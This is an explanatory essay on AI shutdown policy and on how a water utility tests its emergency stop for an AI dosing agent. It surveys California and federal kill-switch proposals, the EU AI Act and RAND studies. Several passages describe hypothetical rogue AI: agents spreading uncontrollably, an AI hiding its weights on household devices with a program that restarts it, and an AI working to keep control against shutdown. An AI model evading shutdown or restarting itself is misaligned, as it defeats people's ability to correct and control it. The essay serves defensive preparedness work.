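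In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. On 18 September 2026 he signed an order that asked experts to reconsider the idea. He said an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*). The order did not require a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026), but it asked for proposals under which an independent organisation would keep verifying that a switch works (Random Length News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

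The resulting recommendations, released in mid-November, would let state officials halt a model before any harm occurs. The federal bill allows this only if something else has already gone wrong. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu, adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passes. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is meant for companies that refuse to act themselves. Developers would have to show they can shut a model down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

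A shorter reporting deadline would help, but both deadlines are slow compared with software. Agents that together take 25 actions a second take 4.3 million in 48 hours and 32 million in 15 days. Reports are useful for preventing the next incident and for deciding whether a long one needs a stop order, but they can't replace an automatic cutoff by the company.

The panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Such a cap would limit how a self-adapting system changes, which could matter more than a switch that works on only one version. The panel's proposals have no force until the legislature acts, and lawmakers could propose bills from 7 December. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill in Congress, would as introduced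 have barred states from adding some audit and incident-reporting duties. Its Democratic sponsor has been rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

In the UK a shutdown power has got no further than a proposed amendment.

The European Union instead gives the power to stop a system to the people using it. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". This wording allows for cases where simply switching a system off would be unsafe, as do the federal bill's provisions on backups. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water. A dosing agent plausibly counts, since its failure could endanger health, although a utility with independent trips might argue that the trips are the safety components. The duty was due to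 apply from August 2026, but a later law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

### Is a government switch worth having?

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the federal bill, points out that no law now guarantees that a developer can shut down a system that has slipped out of control. Building in a way to do this costs least before release, but a company racing its competitors has reasons to put it off. Another statement in the sponsors' press release, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will sell into riskier markets sooner, and calls the bill a "braking system that lets American AI accelerate". Water utilities are one of those markets, and a careful one would probably pay more for a product it could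 stop.

Opponents doubt that officials could use the power in time. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, as saying it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to resolve a cyber intrusion immediately. The July breach supports his view, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, a secretary with full legal authority wouldn't have known which company to order. But officials would have enough time to issue an order if an attack lasted for months or if many people were using a model to cause harm.

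Thierer also thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well. The bill's text gives him some support, because a secretary in a dispute with a company could probably find an unintended goal somewhere in its product's behaviour, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. Supporters can reply that the order must be proportionate and that the secretary must explain it to Congress. They can also point to June, when officials had no dedicated law and used export controls instead, and everyone lost access. If officials will intervene anyway, a law with graduated steps and a right of appeal seems better than export controls, which have neither. The bill would be safer still if a court had to confirm each order within a few days.

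Another objection to stop orders is that people depend on the AI being stopped, and this objection gets stronger as AI spreads. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) mentions the worry about continuity among businesses that rely on a model. Suppose one in 50 of America's 50,000 community water systems used the same model. A single order would switch 1,000 systems to backup automation in the same minute, and those with no working backup couldn't borrow operators from neighbours with the same problem. An official who knew this might hesitate to give the order even when it was needed. The bill's attention to backups is the right response, but only the utility can make sure that its own backup works.

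Finally, Thierer argues that a legal minimum can become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet without doing more. This seems right for a switch that nobody tests. The federal bill provides for an audit after a company carries out an order, but doesn't itself require a test beforehand. California's proposal for continuing verification is better, if the verifiers are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the companies. The panel suggests that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

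On balance, a federal power to order a stop is worth having for served models, because their developers can carry out the order. Its supporters should claim no more than that. Copies on other people's computers would keep running, and a utility that treated the federal power as its own emergency stop would be relying on someone unfamiliar with its equipment, such as its dosing pump.

The waterworks can set out its own part of the rules in a page. Any operator may order a handover without asking the vendor or the state. The plant manager and the engineer each hold the vendor's emergency number and may ask it to suspend the utility's account. If an operator receives a message presented as an official shutdown order, they should put the plant on conventional automation before checking the message. Nobody should restart the agent because of a message alone.

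### Last resorts

If copies of the system spread around the world and no owner or developer could remove them, governments would have only drastic options. Michael Vermeer examined three for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and found none reliable.

One is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere that can damage electronics within its line of sight. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. From that height a pulse can reach roughly 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering all of it would take at least 34 explosions, and more in practice because the areas they reach would have to overlap. Nobody knows how much modern equipment would fail, and a shielded data centre might survive while the hospitals around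 it lost power. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but it has no central switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, designed to route messages around a break. Some governments have cut off their own countries by ordering a few providers to do it. A worldwide shutdown would need nearly every government to agree quickly, and they would lose much of the communication they needed to organise it. Even then, copies already running on a computer would keep running.

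The remaining option is to use other AI against the copies. A specialised program could find and delete them, or spread across networks and use up the computing power they need. It would have to be good enough at breaking into computers to beat the system it was chasing. It would also have to stay under its makers' control, which is the same problem the first system posed. Its makers would need to build and test it before the emergency.

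A pulse or an internet shutdown would hit the waterworks as well. The waterworks would lose its agent, weather forecasts, link to the vendor and perhaps mains power at the same time. The town would then depend on whoever at the plant still knew how to run the pumps by hand.

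## Rehearse the stop and running without the AI

While nothing is wrong, the utility has to test whether the stop works and whether anyone can still run the pumps by hand. On an ordinary day, nobody would notice that a relay had stuck or that a contractor had joined two networks. ITPro reports a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells security software and so has an interest in a high figure, but the result also exceeded its own forecast of 60%.

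### A test programme

The utility should test in this order:

1. Trace everything the stop touches.
2. Trip each layer of the stop alone.
3. Trip all the layers together while the plant is busy.
4. Do it again with key staff absent or misinformed.
5. Repeat the tests after every approved change to the AI.

Tracing dependencies often reveals services that the plant shares with the systems it is supposed to run without. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) lists common examples, including login servers, backups and clocks. If the conventional automation gets the time from a server in the agent zone, isolating that zone could make the automation's clock gradually drift, so that it runs the pumps at the wrong times.

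Testing the layers separately matters because a working layer hides a broken one when they are tested together. Suppose the stop has four layers, any one of which can halt the agent, and each layer independently has a 10% chance of being broken. Tripping all four at once will halt the agent 99.99% of the time, even though there is a 34% chance that at least one layer is broken.

Testing each layer separately can't reveal whether the layers interfere with each other, so the utility also needs the combined test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolating only one or a few vital systems may not reveal every dependency. It suggests isolating in stages, starting with remote logins, and deciding in advance what will trigger each stage. A drill should continue to complete isolation. Engineers can try it on the test computer first, then at the plant on a busy evening with the hilltop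 tank nearly full.

For the fourth test, the person directing the drill can show the operators a message calling the alarm a mistake and tell the engineer not to answer the phone. CISA tells infrastructure operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and vendors may be unreliable in a crisis, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). The crew should therefore work from a printed plan.

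A change to the agent doesn't alter the relay, but a new script may start a process or open a session that no earlier test covered. The utility can't trip the whole plant every week, so it can use the test computer to test the software layers against each candidate. It can run the full test after each new permission or connection, and at least every three months.

Drills are better at finding design faults than at proving reliability. After five years of quarterly drills without a failure, the utility could be 95% confident only that the stop fails less than 14% of the time.

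### What to measure

The utility should set the pass marks before the drill.

| Measure | How to take it | Pass mark at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the order to the last effect of the agent's commands, using the controllers' log | 1 second for the channel, 10 seconds for everything else |
| Actions completed after the order | Count them on the machines that receive the agent's requests | None |
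| Connections still open | Try to reach the agent zone from outside, and the reverse | None except the diode and the monitoring link |
| Time under manual control | Hours the crew keeps chlorine and pressure in range without the agent or the automation | 6 hours each quarter, 24 hours once a year |
| False stops | Count stops that had no real cause | No more than 2 a year |

Observers should also record how long staff took to notice the problem and decide what to do. The limit on false stops protects the staff's trust in the alarm. With one false stop a month and one real emergency in ten years, 120 of every 121 stops would be false, and operators would learn to reset the system without checking for a problem.

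### When the button costs too much to press

A stop that passes every technical test is still useless if the town can't manage without the agent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

The clearest figures come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. It also cautions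 that the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or season might explain part of the fall.

Research on pilots suggests that mental skills fade more than hands-on ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots still handled the controls and scanned the instruments well, even if they rarely practised, but had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Earlier research had found a significant decline in such skills after four months without flying.

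Hand skills may also decline somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice. The groups also differed in rank and type of route, so practice may not be the only cause.

A waterworks operator will therefore probably forget how to work out what the plant is doing before forgetting how to open a valve. Practice should include diagnosing a fault from gauges and hand samples. Quarterly drills fit the four-month finding reasonably well. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because pilots move further away from the task.

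A utility also needs enough skilled people to keep running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to run vital systems in isolation for three months. If the conventional automation failed during that time and running the plant by hand took two trained people per eight-hour shift, the utility would have 42 places to fill each week. That would take nine people working five shifts each, with no allowance for illness. A utility that has cut its trained staff to four could keep going for only a few days.

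Operators who depend on the agent will also be slower to stop it. Suppose a faulty agent would cause $2 million of damage and a stop would prevent all of it. If a handover costs $500, stopping is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 0.025%. If nobody can run the plant without the agent, and a stop would cost the town $800,000 in lost water supply, the chance has to exceed 40%. Operators might let a faulty agent run for weeks before they were that sure.

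### Restart

The utility should set the conditions for a restart before it needs them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an incident from removing the threat. If people relax containment before they have removed the threat, they will have to contain it again.

The engineer needs an old version from before the fault began. If staff have a 20% chance of noticing a fault in any week, there is a 4.4% chance that it goes unnoticed for 14 weeks. Going back 14 weekly versions would therefore give about 95% confidence that the version predates the fault. As with any rollback, the notes and scripts must come from the same date as the version, and a version that old needs the same tests as a new candidate.

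The engineer should trust sensor records only where the protected log agrees with laboratory samples that staff took by hand, and should leave the rest out of the next retraining.

The agent may also have made changes outside its own files, such as to database entries, accounts, or jobs waiting on other machines. Staff can look for these changes by comparing each machine the agent could write to with a copy from before the fault. Gruetzemacher describes an extreme, hypothetical case in which an AI hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when containment relaxes. On a much smaller scale, a forgotten script on the waterworks' database server could restart the agent.

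He also recommends bringing systems back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics. At the waterworks, the agent could read the sensors and recommend settings for a few days while the automation stays in control. The engineer and the plant manager then both sign off on its return to service. They should state the version, the date of its notes and the records they excluded, and have someone from a neighbouring utility check their work.

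### What national exercises have found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants were seven current or former senior US officials, ten government staff and 33 analysts. They played members of the National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

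In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

Their choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They couldn't both prepare militarily against China, as a Chinese attack would require, and cooperate rapidly with China, as a rogue AI would require. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do it and didn't know what to unplug first. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure.

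The scenario offers some evidence that experienced officials would lack basic information in such a crisis. It assumed that the agents had already spread, so it doesn't show how likely that is, and nobody shut down a real system. A utility can prepare its part by listing what it can disconnect, how quickly, and how long the town can manage afterwards.

In its separate study of preparedness, RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers write protocols for escalating an incident and train with them regularly.

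Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A response plan can help only with the first kind. The second kind must be prevented, for example with physical shutdown controls on power plants that no software can bypass. For recoverable accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an AI that is working to keep control, he recommends increasingly severe measures that stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

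This division is sensible but hard to apply during an incident. Responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, and the framework leaves detection and verification to later work. The RAND participants struggled with a similar question. The waterworks can partly avoid it by starting with a handover in both cases, because a mistaken handover does so little harm. Gruetzemacher makes a related argument that national leaders will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can get through it.

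### A drill at the waterworks

The operators know that a drill will happen this month, but not when. The engineer has agreed to be unreachable until Friday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Thursday, 14:00:00 | The drill director's program uses the agent's account to try to reach the valve controllers. The firewall blocks it and raises the alarm. |
| 14:00:01 | The controllers have discarded the agent's settings, the relay has broken the channel, and the conventional automation is running the plant. |
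| 14:00:10 | The firewalls have isolated the agent zone, and the server has revoked the credentials and frozen the processes. Sunday's retraining is still on the schedule. |
| 14:03 | A planted message blames a faulty sensor and asks for a reset. The operator refuses, because the printed plan requires two signatures. |
| 14:06 | The program that checks the stop from outside reports one waiting job. |
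| 14:14 | The operator switches off the training computer at the wall. |
| 14:30 | The director announces that the automation has failed too. The plant shuts down, and the hilltop tank supplies the town. |
| 15:50 | Two operators have tested the water and started the plant by hand. |
| 21:50 | After six hours under manual control, the automation takes over again. |
| Friday, 09:00 | The engineer, the manager and a visitor from another utility begin the restart checks. |
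| Friday, 15:00 | An approved version of the agent starts, but can only recommend settings. |
| Monday, 09:00 | The engineer and the manager sign, and the channel reopens. |

The layer that should have cancelled the retraining failed because the firewalls closed before the server's command reached the training computer. Both layers had passed when tested separately. The outside check caught the failure because it has its own read-only link to every machine in the agent zone. Without this check, the Sunday retraining would have gone ahead and might have overwritten files that investigators needed.

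The engineer changes the order so that the server cancels the schedule first, and limits that step to two seconds so that a stuck command can't delay the firewalls. The utility then repeats the full trip.

The tank lost about 133 cubic metres before the plant restarted, well within its reserve. But during the manual run, one operator set the dosing pump for a flow of 40 litres a second when the plant was treating only 32, so the dose was 1.5 milligrams per litre instead of 1.2. A colleague found the error with a hand test half an hour later. The operator had remembered how to work the pump but forgotten to adjust it to the flow, so the utility adds that calculation to the printed plan and every quarterly drill.
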